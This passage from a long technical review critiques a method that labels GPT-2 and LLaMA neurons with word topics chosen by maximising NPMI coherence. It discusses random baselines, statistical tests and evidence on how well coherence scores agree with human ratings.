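
The complete paths include the effect of later layers, but under artificial conditions. With no input text, those layers receive only one neuron's output. In normal use, they also receive contributions from the current token and thousands of other neurons. Because the layers are nonlinear, they may respond very differently to a neuron in isolation than to the same neuron while the model processes a sentence.

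The choice of path can change the description of a neuron. For neuron 5201 in layer 26 of GPT-2 XL, the complete path yields four topics among the promoted words: days of the week, informal speech, software, and throwing and hitting a ball. The immediate path yields eight topics. Informal speech, software and sport appear again, but days of the week do not, and there are new topics that Lim and Lauw label pop music, exploration and medicine.

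### From 900 tokens to a graph of words

For each neuron, Lim and Lauw keep the 900 tokens with the highest scores as a promoted pool and the 900 with the lowest as a suppressed pool. They match both pools to a vocabulary of the 40,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, excluding stop words. They drop tokens that match no word and merge variants such as "Market" and "market". In GPT-2 small, this leaves an average of 388 words in the promoted pool and 217 in the suppressed pool for MLP neurons on the complete path.

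Lim and Lauw then turn each pool into a graph in which every word is a point and every pair of words is an edge, weighted by the pair's NPMI in Wikipedia. They rely on their earlier finding that this score correlates at 0.66 with human ratings. A topic is a group of ten words, and its score is the average weight of the 45 edges between them. The task is to find the ten-word cliques (groups in which every pair is connected) with the greatest total weight.

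A pool of 400 words contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ different groups of ten, far too many to check. Lim and Lauw first cut the pool into smaller word sets with a procedure they call the star heuristic:

1. Delete every edge with an NPMI below 0.1, then every word with fewer than ten edges left.
2. Treat each remaining word as the centre of a star made up of the words still connected to it, and rank the stars by average edge weight.
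3. Go down the ranking and turn each star into a word set, which consists of the centre and up to 23 of its most strongly connected neighbours. Skip any star whose centre is already taken, and leave out neighbours that are already taken.
4. Keep the set if it has at least ten words.

Lim and Lauw then run an exact search for the ten words in each set with the highest total NPMI across their pairs. The search is an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. Each word has a variable for whether it is in the topic, and each pair has one for whether its NPMI counts. The program must select exactly ten words and 45 pairs, and a pair can count only if both its words are in the topic. A set of 24 words has 1,961,256 possible topics. If the solver does not finish within two or three minutes, Lim and Lauw keep the best topic it has found.

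A star guarantees only that each outer word is related to the central one. Two outer words may be unrelated to each other, so a topic's average can fall below the 0.1 that the heuristic requires for each edge.

### Neuron 245

Lim and Lauw illustrate the method with neuron 245 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, on the complete path. The neuron's promoted pool yields six topics.

| Topic | Label | Words in the set | NPMI |
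|---|---|---|---|
| wholesale, price, demand, sell, product, value, market, markets, domestic, consumers | finance | 15 | 0.197 |
| long, pale, black, white, thin, green, upper, wide, dark, finely | visuals | 24 | 0.187 |
| sit, hall, lying, resting, corner, sitting, ceiling, arch, floor, kneeling | places | 16 | 0.106 |
| est, line, lines, ind, yard, platform, platforms, avenues, street, avenue | places | 10 | 0.103 |
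| stage, open, round, draw, away, trophy, minute, held, minutes, competition | sports | 10 | 0.102 |
| slip, run, straight, hands, hand, ability, holding, chance, ball, grab | sports | 10 | 0.069 |

The finance topic is easy to recognise, and most people would probably accept the list of visual words. The fourth topic looks weaker because it contains three singular-plural pairs, which the method treats as separate words, and two fragments, "est" and "ind".

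The pool contains 541 words, but only 60 are in the six topics. Another 25 are in a word set but not in its best ten, and 456 are in no set. Some of these may be noise, and others may belong to themes too small to find, because a theme with only six or seven words in the pool cannot fill a topic of ten.

The search also ignores rank within the pool. The 880th word counts as much as the first, so a topic may consist entirely of words that the neuron promotes rather weakly, while its strongest words are among the 456 left over. A result such as "finance, 0.197" therefore doesn't show whether finance words head the neuron's list, though a reader might reasonably assume they do.

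### A search that maximises its own score

A more serious problem with these numbers is that the method searches for the ten words with the highest NPMI and then reports that same NPMI as evidence that the neuron is meaningful. With so many lists to choose from, some will score well by luck.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the pairs in a pool of 400 unrelated words have NPMI values with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure). The average of the 45 pairs in a randomly chosen list of ten then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√45, or about 0.015. A list that averages 0.14 is more than nine standard deviations above zero. If that list were simply the neuron's top ten words, luck would be very unlikely to explain its score. But the pool contains 2.6 × 10¹⁹ possible lists of ten, and the best of them should average roughly 0.14 even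 though the words are unrelated. The star heuristic examines only a small part of these lists, so its best score will usually be below the maximum, but it is designed to look where the scores are high.

Lim and Lauw acknowledge that the number of possible topics in a random pool can "create a false illusion of interpretability". As a baseline, they generate 50,000 pools of randomly chosen GPT-2 tokens, run the same search with the same settings, and compare the scores. NPMI values from this method mean very little without such a control, and this is the right kind because in both cases the search has the same opportunity to find lists that score well by chance.

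### GPT-2 against random pools

The best topic in a promoted pool has an average NPMI between 0.188 and 0.232 across the four sizes of GPT-2 and the four paths. The average for random pools is 0.145 in the main results table but 0.097 in the appendix table. The paper does not explain this difference, and the GPT-2 rows that appear in both tables are identical. The two random rows also have different total numbers of topics, 288,091 and 261,949, so they may come from different runs or different filtering.

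The promoted pools score higher than either figure, by 0.043 to 0.087 if the main table is correct and by 0.091 to 0.135 if the appendix is.

The discrepancy can determine whether a claim about a single neuron is credible. The best topic of neuron 245 scores 0.197. Random pools in the main table have a standard deviation of 0.03, so if their scores are roughly normally distributed, about 4 per cent of them would score at least as high. In a model with 36,864 MLP neurons, about 1,500 would then have an equally good topic by chance. With the standard deviation from the appendix, the share falls below 0.1 per cent.

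The number of topics is weaker evidence than their scores. Lim and Lauw take multiple topics in one neuron as a sign of superposition, but random pools also contain an average of 5.77 topics. Neuron 245 has six topics, and only the first two score above 0.145, the average for the best topic in a random pool, so the case for the other four is weak. Some neurons do have noticeably more topics than chance predicts. MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL average 10.88 on the complete path, but those in GPT-2 medium average 4.89, which is below the random baseline.

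Suppressed pools score lower, with their best topics averaging between 0.155 and 0.216. These averages exclude pools in which the search found no topic. The exclusion hardly affects random pools, since almost all of them have a topic, but 35.6 per cent of the suppressed pools of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, on the complete path, have none. Counting these empty pools as zero would lower that group's average from 0.216 to 0.139, just below the main table's random figure. The same correction leaves all the promoted averages at 0.177 or higher, so the result for promoted words still holds.

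Lim and Lauw also filter out "stop topics", which are topics with more than five words that appear in over 2.5 per cent of all topics. These can score very well. For neuron 5201 in GPT-2 XL, the topic containing the weekdays has an NPMI of 0.331, while the next highest has 0.179. Removing it is sensible if the aim is to find informative themes. But a neuron that promotes the days of the week is easy to describe, and this rule excludes its clearest topic.

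### What p < 0.001 means here

Lim and Lauw report that the best-topic scores of GPT-2 neurons differ from those of random pools (Mann-Whitney U test, p < 0.001). The test is based on how often a score from one group exceeds a score from the other, which is half the time if the groups are alike.

With 36,864 neurons and 50,000 random pools, a win rate of 50.7 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, would be enough for p < 0.001. The test also assumes independent observations, but neurons that share an output matrix are not fully independent, so the p-value probably understates the uncertainty.

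The win rate is more informative than the p-value, and one can estimate it from the published means and standard deviations by assuming roughly normal distributions. For promoted pools of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, on the complete path, the neuron's win rate is about 80 per cent against the main table's baseline and about 94 per cent against the appendix's, which is a substantial effect. For suppressed pools on GPT-2 XL's Lo-C path, which average 0.155, the win rate is only about 55 per cent against the main baseline, even though both results are reported with p < 0.001.

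### Is a random pool a strict enough comparison?

The GPT-2 baseline is stricter than necessary in one respect. Random pools contain 559 words on average, more than the promoted pools on any path, because the neurons' tokens more often match no word or duplicate one another. A pool of 559 words has about 40 times as many possible ten-word topics as a pool of 388, so the search is more likely to find one that scores well by chance.

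In another respect, the baseline is easy to beat. Each random pool is drawn arbitrarily from the vocabulary, but a neuron's pool comes from multiplying a vector by the output matrix, which tends to select similar tokens. A vector that gives "Monday" a high score will usually give "Tuesday" one too, whether it comes from a trained neuron or consists of random numbers. Part of a neuron's advantage over random pools may therefore come from the output matrix rather than the neuron.

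*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* discusses a similar effect for sentences, which it calls "local semantic coherence". Sentences whose activations are close together tend to resemble one another, so the sentences farthest along a direction can share a theme for that reason alone.

A stricter baseline would take random vectors of the same length as a neuron's output weights, process them the same way, and search the resulting pools. Lim and Lauw do not report one. In a similar test by Geva and colleagues, human readers found patterns in fewer tokens for random vectors than for neurons, so neurons would probably keep some advantage. But those readers saw 30 tokens per vector, and a search through 900 could pick up much weaker clustering. A network with untrained weights could also serve as a control. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) used a randomly initialised GPT-2 this way when it tested whether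 a classifier could recover a document's topics from a model's activations.

The published baseline shows that the pools of tokens that GPT-2 neurons promote contain more related words than arbitrary pools do. This rules out the simplest objection, that the topics come only from searching through a lot of words. However, the baseline cannot separate what training put into the neuron from what was already in the output matrix.

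### LLaMA

The results for LLaMA are much weaker. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and few of them are whole words, so Lim and Lauw rebuild words from the pieces in the token pool. A few hundred pieces can combine into a very large number of words, so they shrink the pool in steps of 50 until it yields fewer than 900. They also lower the threshold for an edge from 0.1 to 0.025 and allow larger word sets for promoted words. These changes make it unsafe to compare the LLaMA and GPT-2 scores directly, but each model has its own random baseline.

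| LLaMA pools | Average NPMI of the best topic |
|---|---|
| Promoted, complete paths | 0.122 to 0.130 |
| Promoted, immediate paths | 0.094 to 0.103 |
| Suppressed, complete paths | 0.052 to 0.102 |
| Suppressed, immediate paths | 0.091 to 0.105 |
| Random | 0.099 |

Only promoted words on the complete paths clearly beat the baseline. Lim and Lauw conclude that the other pools are either indistinguishable from random pools or weaker than them. Yet the differences are statistically significant at p < 0.001, even where the neurons score lower than chance.

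Pool size, rather than topics, might explain even the positive result. In the layers Lim and Lauw sampled, promoted pools on the complete paths contain over 600 words in the 7-billion-parameter model and just over 300 in the 13-billion one, while random pools contain 174. The search therefore has many more possible lists to choose from for these neurons than for the baseline, roughly 300,000 times as many in the smaller model. On the immediate paths, where the pools have 143 to 166 words, the neurons score about the same as random pools. A fair test would use random pools of the same size as the neurons' pools.

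The average coherence over all topics in a pool supports the same conclusion. For promoted words on the complete paths, it is 0.030 or 0.031 in the smaller model and 0.039 in the larger one, compared with 0.038 for random pools. So a typical LLaMA topic is no more coherent than a random one. These pools also contain about seven topics each, compared with about five in random pools, which tends to raise the score of their best topic.

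In the larger model, for example, the best topic for neuron 206 in layer 3 has an NPMI of 0.115. It includes "dna, rna, bases, acid" and is clearly about cell biology. The neuron's sixth topic includes "dean, pull, sally, hang, ghost" and scores −0.053. Lim and Lauw say this topic seems incoherent, which matches its low score, and offer "horror trope" as their best guess.

They suggest three reasons for the weaker results:

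- Larger models may spread each concept over more neurons, so that less of it is visible in any single one.
- LLaMA's training text is larger and more varied than GPT-2's, and it may have learned concepts that hardly appear in Wikipedia. A Wikipedia-based score cannot detect these.
- LLaMA works with pieces of words, and rebuilding whole words from them may lose information.

The study does not test these explanations against one another. The GPT-2 results give little support to the explanation about size, since the best topics of MLP neurons on the complete path score 0.202 on average in the smallest model and 0.232 in the largest. The explanation about word pieces seems more plausible, because the rebuilding step can add words that a neuron does not promote. The method also always gives a neuron a positive activation, but LLaMA's neurons can have strongly negative activations, which swap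 the promoted and suppressed words.

### The topic-modelling check

The analysis so far uses only the model's weights, but Lim and Lauw also add a check that uses text. They argue that if a neuron's word groups describe it accurately, a collection of documents should activate neurons whose topics suit the collection, and those topics should be comparable in quality to the ones produced by a topic model trained on it. They call this zero-shot topic modelling because GPT-2 is not trained on the collection.

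Lim and Lauw run the documents through GPT-2. In each layer, every token casts ten votes for the most active coordinates of the running vector. Coordinates with enough votes supply candidate topics, and a greedy algorithm picks the final set, favouring topics with a high NPMI in the collection and limiting how many words any two topics share. They compare the results with two neural topic models, ProdLDA and CTM, and with BERTopic, which groups documents by their embeddings. They also form composite topics for ProdLDA and CTM and apply the same greedy selection to them.

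The following results are for 20 topics from 20NewsGroup, a standard collection of newsgroup posts.

| Source of topics | NPMI in 20NewsGroup | NPMI in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| ProdLDA | −0.059 | 0.045 |
| ProdLDA, with selection | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| CTM | −0.060 | 0.052 |
| CTM, with selection | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| BERTopic | −0.002 | 0.069 |
| GPT-2, four sizes and two paths | 0.164 to 0.197 | 0.112 to 0.140 |

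GPT-2 scores 0.164 to 0.197, against 0.085 for the best baseline. But its topics were also selected for their NPMI in the same collection, so this is again a score that the method maximises. The effect can be large. In the table, composite topics and selection raise ProdLDA's score by 0.144, which is more than the remaining gap between ProdLDA and any version of GPT-2.

Selection was possible on both sides, but GPT-2 probably supplied more candidates. In GPT-2 small, 20.57 per cent of the 9,216 coordinates (about 1,900) passed the vote, and each can supply several topics, while the final set needs only 20.

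NPMI in Wikipedia is a better test, because the greedy algorithm does not optimise it. GPT-2 still scores higher on 20NewsGroup and on a collection of BBC news articles, where it scores 0.106 to 0.123 against 0.077. On M10, a collection of very short documents, GPT-2 is well ahead on the score used for selection (0.135 to 0.180 against 0.067) but behind on Wikipedia NPMI (0.021 to 0.045 against 0.057). On DBLP, another collection of short documents, most versions of GPT-2 are also behind the best baseline on Wikipedia NPMI.

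The check is therefore decent evidence that one can assemble a good set of topics from GPT-2's weights, at least for newsgroup posts and news. It is weaker evidence that the topics describe what the chosen coordinates respond to. A better test of that would run the same selection on coordinates that the documents did not activate. If those produced equally good topics, the votes would have contributed nothing. Lim and Lauw do not report this comparison.

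### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the search on the neurons of a newer language model, with or without a stricter baseline. Lim's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Perspectives on interpretability for neural text representations*, again describes the neuron work as a graph problem "optimising on automated coherence metric scores".

Other researchers use co-occurrence scores for latents instead of neurons, as in *Model Directions, Not Words*. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* learns a distribution over words for each latent by fitting the latents' activations to the words in a set of documents. A separate background distribution accounts for words that are frequent throughout the documents. The paper then merges latents with similar words into fewer topics and reports higher coherence than strong topic models. These scores apply to the merged topics, so they are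 not evidence about any single latent.

Other work still scores individual neurons or directions, but uses embeddings instead of a reference corpus. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) splits a model's output matrix into singular directions and calculates the average cosine similarity between the matrix rows for each direction's top tokens. The paper notes that a high value may reflect a shared script or grammatical function as well as a shared meaning.

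*TopK Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron using the tokens whose average activation is above a threshold. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of these tokens, gives more weight to frequent tokens, and sorts the similarities into bins. The score is the entropy of this distribution, and the paper treats low entropy as a sign that the tokens are semantically coherent. However, entropy measures only how widely the similarities are spread across the bins. If all the tokens were equally unrelated, their similarities could all fall into the same bin near zero, and the entropy would be as low as for a set of near-synonyms.

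*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) is the closest successor in aim to Lim and Lauw's work. It also splits a single neuron into several groups of words, which it calls vocabulary channels. Unlike Lim and Lauw's word groups, a channel is a vector, so one can remove it from the neuron's weights and see what changes. One channel of a neuron in Google's Gemma-2 has the top tokens "wasn't, weren't, didn't, can't, isn't". When the model generates text from the neuron's output weights, about 18 per cent of the tokens are of this kind. Removing the channel reduces the share to about 2 per cent, while removing an unrelated channel leaves it near 18. Lim and Lauw's search excludes stop words, so it would probably have missed this group.

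## How well coherence scores match human judgement

Lim and Lauw justify using NPMI to score GPT-2's neurons on the grounds that it agrees with human judgement. The evidence for this comes mostly from topic modelling. Researchers showed people the top words of a topic, asked how well the words belonged together, and compared the answers with the score. Most of these studies report a correlation, which is 1 if scores and ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Coherence scores do well at comparing whole topic models but noticeably worse at judging a single list of words, which is the task involved in scoring a neuron.

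### The first comparisons

In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) asked nine people to rate 237 LDA topics from 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books on a scale from 1 (useless) to 3 (useful). The raters were to consider whether a topic was easy to label and whether they could imagine using it in a search interface to find documents on a subject. All nine gave the top rating to a topic that began "space, earth, moon, science" and the bottom rating to one that began "dog, moment, hand, face, love".

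The group then compared the ratings with 15 automatic measures. The most consistent was average PMI, with co-occurrences counted in ten-word windows of Wikipedia. Its rank correlation with the average rating was 0.77 for both news and books. A single rater's correlation with the average of the other eight was 0.73 for news and 0.78 for books, so PMI predicted the average rating about as well as a single rater did. Measures based on WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, did much worse, with correlations from −0.15 to 0.66.

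Newman and colleagues add that the useless topics were "stable and robust statistical features" of the texts, not accidents of the program. A list of words can therefore reflect a regular pattern in the texts even if it makes no sense to a reader.

Mimno and colleagues tested UMass on more specialised material. Two experts from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke judged 148 topics from 300,000 grant and journal abstracts, rating 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. The study measured agreement with these ratings by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen good topic scores higher than a randomly chosen intermediate or bad one. Chance would give 0.5. UMass reached 0.87 and PMI 0.64. Even topic size, the number of words in the collection that the model assigned to the topic, did better than PMI, at 0.79.

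The UMass ranking was especially reliable at its extremes. The experts had rated 18 of the 20 highest-scoring topics good, but only one of the 20 lowest-scoring topics. One of the top 20 was bad because it combined "cortex" and "fmri" (a type of brain scan), which often occur together but are different concepts.

These experts saw each topic's top 30 words, common phrases, and the grants and papers in which it was most prominent, while raters in most other studies saw only the words. The experts could call a research topic good only if the grants and papers were clearly about the concept the words suggested. Their ratings therefore cover part of what we want to know about a neuron: whether the word list matches the text that activates it.

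Mimno and colleagues also tested a topic model designed to raise the score by favouring words from the same documents. Experts rated 103 of its topics and 97 from ordinary LDA, without knowing which model had produced each one. UMass still predicted the bad topics in both sets, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.80. The new model had better average scores, but 13.5 per cent of its topics were bad, against 16.5 per cent for LDA, and the difference was not statistically significant. Optimising a score may therefore raise it without making the lists much better in people's judgement, which is a mild concern for Lim and Lauw's search because it optimises NPMI much more directly.

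### Whole models and single lists

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, ran a much larger comparison. They used about 900 topics from Wikipedia articles and 900 from the *New York Times*, produced by three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each topic on a three-point scale, with an average of 8.4 ratings per topic.

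One set of correlations compares the nine models for each collection, using scores and ratings averaged over all the topics in each model. The other compares individual topics. The ranges below cover both collections and two reference corpora, Wikipedia and a news archive.

| Score | Correlation across whole models | Correlation across single topics |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.84 to 0.98 | 0.64 to 0.74 |
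| PMI | 0.49 to 0.97 | 0.53 to 0.72 |
| UMass-type score | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

The correlations across whole models are higher because averaging over 50 or more topics cancels many of the errors on individual topics. They are also based on only nine data points per collection, so a correlation of 0.90 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.98.

The last column is the relevant one for neurons. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 to 0.74 means that, for two randomly chosen topics, people rate the higher-scoring one higher 72 to 77 per cent of the time. That is useful for sorting thousands of lists, but a claim about one particular neuron based on these scores would be wrong fairly often.

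The best argument for NPMI is that individual people do no better. A single worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.63 with the average of the others, slightly below NPMI's. A better measure is still possible, because an average of about eight ratings is much more stable than a single one. If the workers' errors are independent, a perfect measure could reach a correlation above 0.9 with that average. A researcher who can afford eight raters per neuron will therefore learn considerably more from them than from NPMI.

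The result also depends on the task people are given. Lau and colleagues compared NPMI with a second human test, in which people try to spot a word added to the list, and found correlations of 0.56 to 0.63 for single topics. The two human tests correlated with each other at only 0.64 to 0.67, so a claim that a score agrees with human judgement is incomplete unless the task is stated.

### C_V and the search for a better score

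Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in corpora, counting methods and raters. To try to resolve it, Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*, broke coherence scores into four parts: how to divide the list, how to count co-occurrences, how to score a pair and how to combine the results. They tested every combination of the available options on the same data, comparing 237,912 variants with human ratings of about 2,600 topics from six datasets. C_V matched the human ratings best.

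| Score, with counts from Wikipedia | Average correlation, ten-word lists | Average correlation, five-word lists | All six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_V | 0.812 | 0.650 | 0.731 |
| NPMI | 0.727 | 0.579 | 0.653 |
| UCI | 0.652 | 0.545 | 0.599 |
| UMass | 0.516 | 0.200 | 0.358 |

UMass does far worse here than in the study that introduced it. It averaged only 0.319 even on the four datasets where Röder and colleagues could count words in the topic models' own documents, so the reference corpus does not explain the gap. Mimno and colleagues used expert raters, a single specialised field, longer lists and a different measure of success, and any of these could have contributed. For work on neurons, the 0.87 is best read as the result for one favourable setting.

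The figure for C_V is somewhat optimistic because the group chose the score and measured its success on the same ratings. They also left out each dataset in turn and found that C_V or a close variant still had the highest average on the remaining five, so the result did not depend on any single dataset. A more informative test would have been to choose a score on five datasets and report its correlation on the sixth. Still, many variants of C_V did almost equally well, so its lead over NPMI is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

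A more serious problem with C_V is that its formula can give a high score to words that never occur together. In an invented corpus of 10,000 documents, ten unrelated words each appear in ten documents. Each pair would share an average of 0.01 documents by chance, so more often than not, no two of the words share a document. If none do, every pair has an NPMI of −0.5 with the smoothing constant that Röder and colleagues use, 10⁻¹². Each word's vector then contains a 1 for the word itself and −0.5 for the other nine. The sum of the ten vectors is −3.5 in every position, and the cosine between each vector and the sum, which C_V averages, is 0.61.

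Ten words with a pairwise NPMI of exactly zero would get a C_V of 0.32, so the score nearly doubles when the words appear together less often than chance would predict. The words' vectors are similar because they are negative in almost all the same places, and the cosine cannot distinguish this from a shared theme. Average NPMI does not have this problem, since it gives the same list a clearly bad score of −0.5.

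In a reference corpus as large as Wikipedia, even unrelated words usually appear together somewhere, so the effect will often be small. The risk is greater when the corpus is small or specialised and the words are rare, and neurons can promote very rare words. Messy text may also cause trouble, as Rahimi and colleagues cite 2022 work that found C_V more sensitive to noisy data than UMass and UCI. For neurons, NPMI seems the safer choice despite its lower average correlation, and a researcher who reports C_V should at least report NPMI as well.

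### The challenge from neural topic models

The studies described so far mostly used LDA and similar models. By 2021, researchers were building neural topic models and using the same scores to show that the new models were better. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers that introduced such models. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none had asked people to evaluate the topics systematically. Only about a quarter stated explicitly which reference corpus they had used.

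The group suspected that the old correlations might not hold for the new topics. In one comparison on Wikipedia articles, the top five words of the neural model's topics had an average NPMI of 0.256, against 0.156 for LDA. One of the neural model's best topics was "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", with an NPMI of 0.456. One of LDA's best was "album, band, music, song, released", with 0.285. Both lists are coherent, but most readers probably wouldn't find the one about fungi that much clearer.

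Hoyle and colleagues trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For each type of model, they tried 164 settings and kept the version with the highest NPMI. Crowdworkers rated the topics and tried to spot words that had been added to them. NPMI indicated a best model in cases where the human results did not.

Neural topic models can produce word lists with high NPMI without helping a reader understand the documents. Many of these models use word embeddings, and some common embeddings are mathematically close to a compressed table of PMI values, which a model can use to produce lists that score well. The same concern applies to transformers, since the output matrix alone can give a neuron's list a good score.

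Doogan and Buntine made a related criticism in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?* (2021). As Rahimi and colleagues summarise it, they argued that researchers had not made clear what "interpretable" means, and that coherence scores are unreliable for short texts and may not suit newer neural models. Hoyle and colleagues cite them for the finding that a score that works in one domain may not predict interpretability in another. Doogan and Buntine proposed calling a topic interpretable if people can label it easily and agree on the label. This standard would suit neurons well, since the aim is to name what a neuron represents. Two readers might both call a list of words coherent but label it differently, one as "trade" and the other as "agriculture", and a coherence score would not show that disagreement.

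### How supporters of the scores responded

Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, described the earlier evidence as "a mixed picture". To collect more, they sampled word lists from three large corpora without using a topic model, so the result would not depend on a particular type of model. They found the average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings that they later cited in their work on GPT-2. This is within the range that Lau and colleagues found for single topics.

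This is the most encouraging evidence for scoring neurons, because it suggests that the correlation between coherence scores and human judgement holds even when a topic model didn't produce the word list. But these lists still came from the statistics of a text collection, whereas a neuron's list comes from a network's weights.

In *Aligning Human and Computational Coherence Evaluations*, a longer version of the work, Lim and Lauw (2024) reaffirm that the coherence scores they selected do not contradict one another. This is reassuring for someone choosing between those scores, but it is weak evidence that the scores match human judgement, because scores that draw on the same co-occurrence counts can easily agree and share the same errors. Lim and Lauw also warn that researchers have underestimated how much the usual smoothing constant, 10⁻¹², affects NPMI.

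Other researchers treat the question as settled. In May 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that coherence scores "correlate strongly with human judgements", citing Röder and colleagues. They used the scores to compare language models of different sizes as components of BERTopic and concluded that size hardly affects topic quality. BERTopic is newer than the studies that established the correlations, so those studies are not enough to support this conclusion.

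### A new test in a specialised field

Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, checked C_V for six types of topic model, including BERTopic, using 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy undergraduates looked at 330 sets of five words, each containing a topic's top four words and one added word, and tried to pick out the added word. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

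| Topic model | C_V, depending on number of topics | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 0.72 to 0.80 | 69% |
| CFMF | 0.69 to 0.72 | 80% |
| BERTopic | 0.52 to 0.62 | 90% |

Of the six models, Top2Vec had the highest C_V, but these students found its topics the hardest to recognise. They found BERTopic's topics the easiest, although its C_V was the second-lowest.

The study's confidence intervals are wide. Some added words were easier to spot than others, but BERTopic still came first after Prouteau and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how similar each added word was to the topic. They also calculated C_V from ten words per topic, while the students saw only four. A topic whose ten words are loosely related but whose top four are puzzling would do well on C_V and badly with the students, and both results would be correct.

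The study shows that in a specialised field, coherence scores can contradict human judgement even when averaged over whole models, where they had seemed to work best. Neurons related to law, chemistry or programming may raise the same problem. The study did not test NPMI, so it is not direct evidence against Lim and Lauw's method.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers now use a language model instead. Rahimi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the words of each topic. In one prompt they asked it to rate how interpretable the topic was, and in another they asked it to give a one-word label and list all the words that did not belong.

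The two prompts could lead to opposite conclusions. With 20 topics from newsgroup posts, LDA seemed better on the first prompt, with an average rating of 1.3 against 0.7 for the neural model ETM. On the second prompt, which gives a higher score when the chatbot rejects fewer words, ETM scored 0.452 and LDA 0.225. ETM also had the higher NPMI, at 0.067 against 0.043.

A score of 0.225 means that the chatbot rejected more than three quarters of the words in LDA's topics. Nobody had added unrelated words to these topics, but the prompt included an instruction to find the words that did not belong, which may have led the chatbot to reject more of them. The rating prompt was also confusing because it called a scale from 0 to 3 a three-point scale, when it has four points. A badly worded question could still distort the answers of today's models, although they are much more capable than GPT-3.5.

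The topics in *Model Directions, Not Words* are descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents, not lists of words, so scores such as NPMI do not apply to them directly. The paper instead introduces "topic judge", a tournament in which a language model repeatedly compares the topics that two topic models assign to a document and chooses the ones that describe it better. To make the comparison fairer, another language model can turn both the descriptions and ordinary word lists into one-sentence summaries.

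The latent-based models matched or exceeded the older ones on coherence scores across eight datasets, and they consistently did better on topic judge. A coherence score measures how related the words in a topic are, while topic judge measures how well the topic fits particular documents. Topic judge is designed to detect topics whose words are related but describe the document poorly.

For neurons, the equivalent would be to show the judge passages that activate the neuron and ask which of two word lists describes them better. This would test something closer to the claim people usually want to make about a neuron. However, a language model can write a fluent one-sentence summary of almost any ten words, so the judge might prefer a good summary of a bad list. Before relying on such a judge, a researcher would need to compare its choices with people's choices on the same material.

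### From topics to neurons

None of these studies asked people to rate the word lists of neurons, so the 0.66 that Lim and Lauw cite for GPT-2 is an extrapolation. There are specific reasons to expect a lower figure for neurons.

The correlation between coherence scores and human ratings depends on how varied the lists are. Newman and colleagues deliberately chose collections that would produce topics of more varied quality than usual, which makes it easier for a score to separate good from bad. Lim and Lauw's search reduces the variety, because it discards most of the possible groups in a neuron's pool and keeps those with high NPMI. If the surviving scores vary only half as much as those behind the 0.66 correlation, and the relation between scores and ratings is otherwise the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.40. People would then prefer the higher-scoring of two lists only 63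 per cent of the time.

Researchers calibrated the scores on lists of whole words, usually with stop words removed, but a neuron may promote word fragments or stop words. A list of these may get a low NPMI even if people could label it easily. For such neurons, the correlation between NPMI and human ratings could even be negative.

The choice of reference corpus seems less worrying, at least for general subjects. In the study by Lau and colleagues, NPMI scores for single Wikipedia topics had a correlation with human ratings of 0.67 when the word counts came from a news archive and 0.64 when they came from Wikipedia itself. For news topics, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.72. Scoring a neuron associated with news or encyclopaedic subjects should therefore not require a corpus that closely matches the model's training text. These results do not cover source code or other text that is rare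 in both corpora.

A direct test would take fairly little work, given that Newman and colleagues needed only nine raters for 237 topics. Raters could judge the top ten words of a few hundred randomly chosen neurons, mixed with lists produced the same way from random vectors. Some of the data may already exist, because Geva and colleagues had graduate students mark the patterns in GPT-2 neurons' top 30 tokens. Comparing the NPMI of those lists with the share of tokens that the students assigned to a pattern would give a first estimate without new ratings.

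## What coherence scores reward and what they miss

A correlation with human ratings shows how often a coherence score is right across many lists. Someone who makes a claim about one neuron also needs to know which lists the score gets wrong. Most of the mistakes are predictable. Words that share a subject often appear together, so co-occurrence scores favour them. But a neuron can also respond to a grammatical role, a spelling or a position in a line, and the words tied to it may not tend to appear together.

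### Related words that seldom appear together

Suppose a neuron promotes both "colour" and "color". In an invented corpus of 10,000 documents, "colour" appears in 200 and "color" in 800. Most writers stick to one spelling, so only 8 documents contain both. If the two spellings occurred independently, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 16 documents would contain both. The PMI is therefore ln(8/16) = −0.69, and dividing it by −ln 0.0008 = 7.13 gives an NPMI of −0.10. The two spellings of the same word thus score lower than two unrelated words, which would score 0.

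The same thing can happen with any words that writers use as alternatives. Röder and colleagues give the example of two competing car brands, which are close in meaning but appear together in few documents. C_V can detect that the brands are related because both occur with "road" and "speed".

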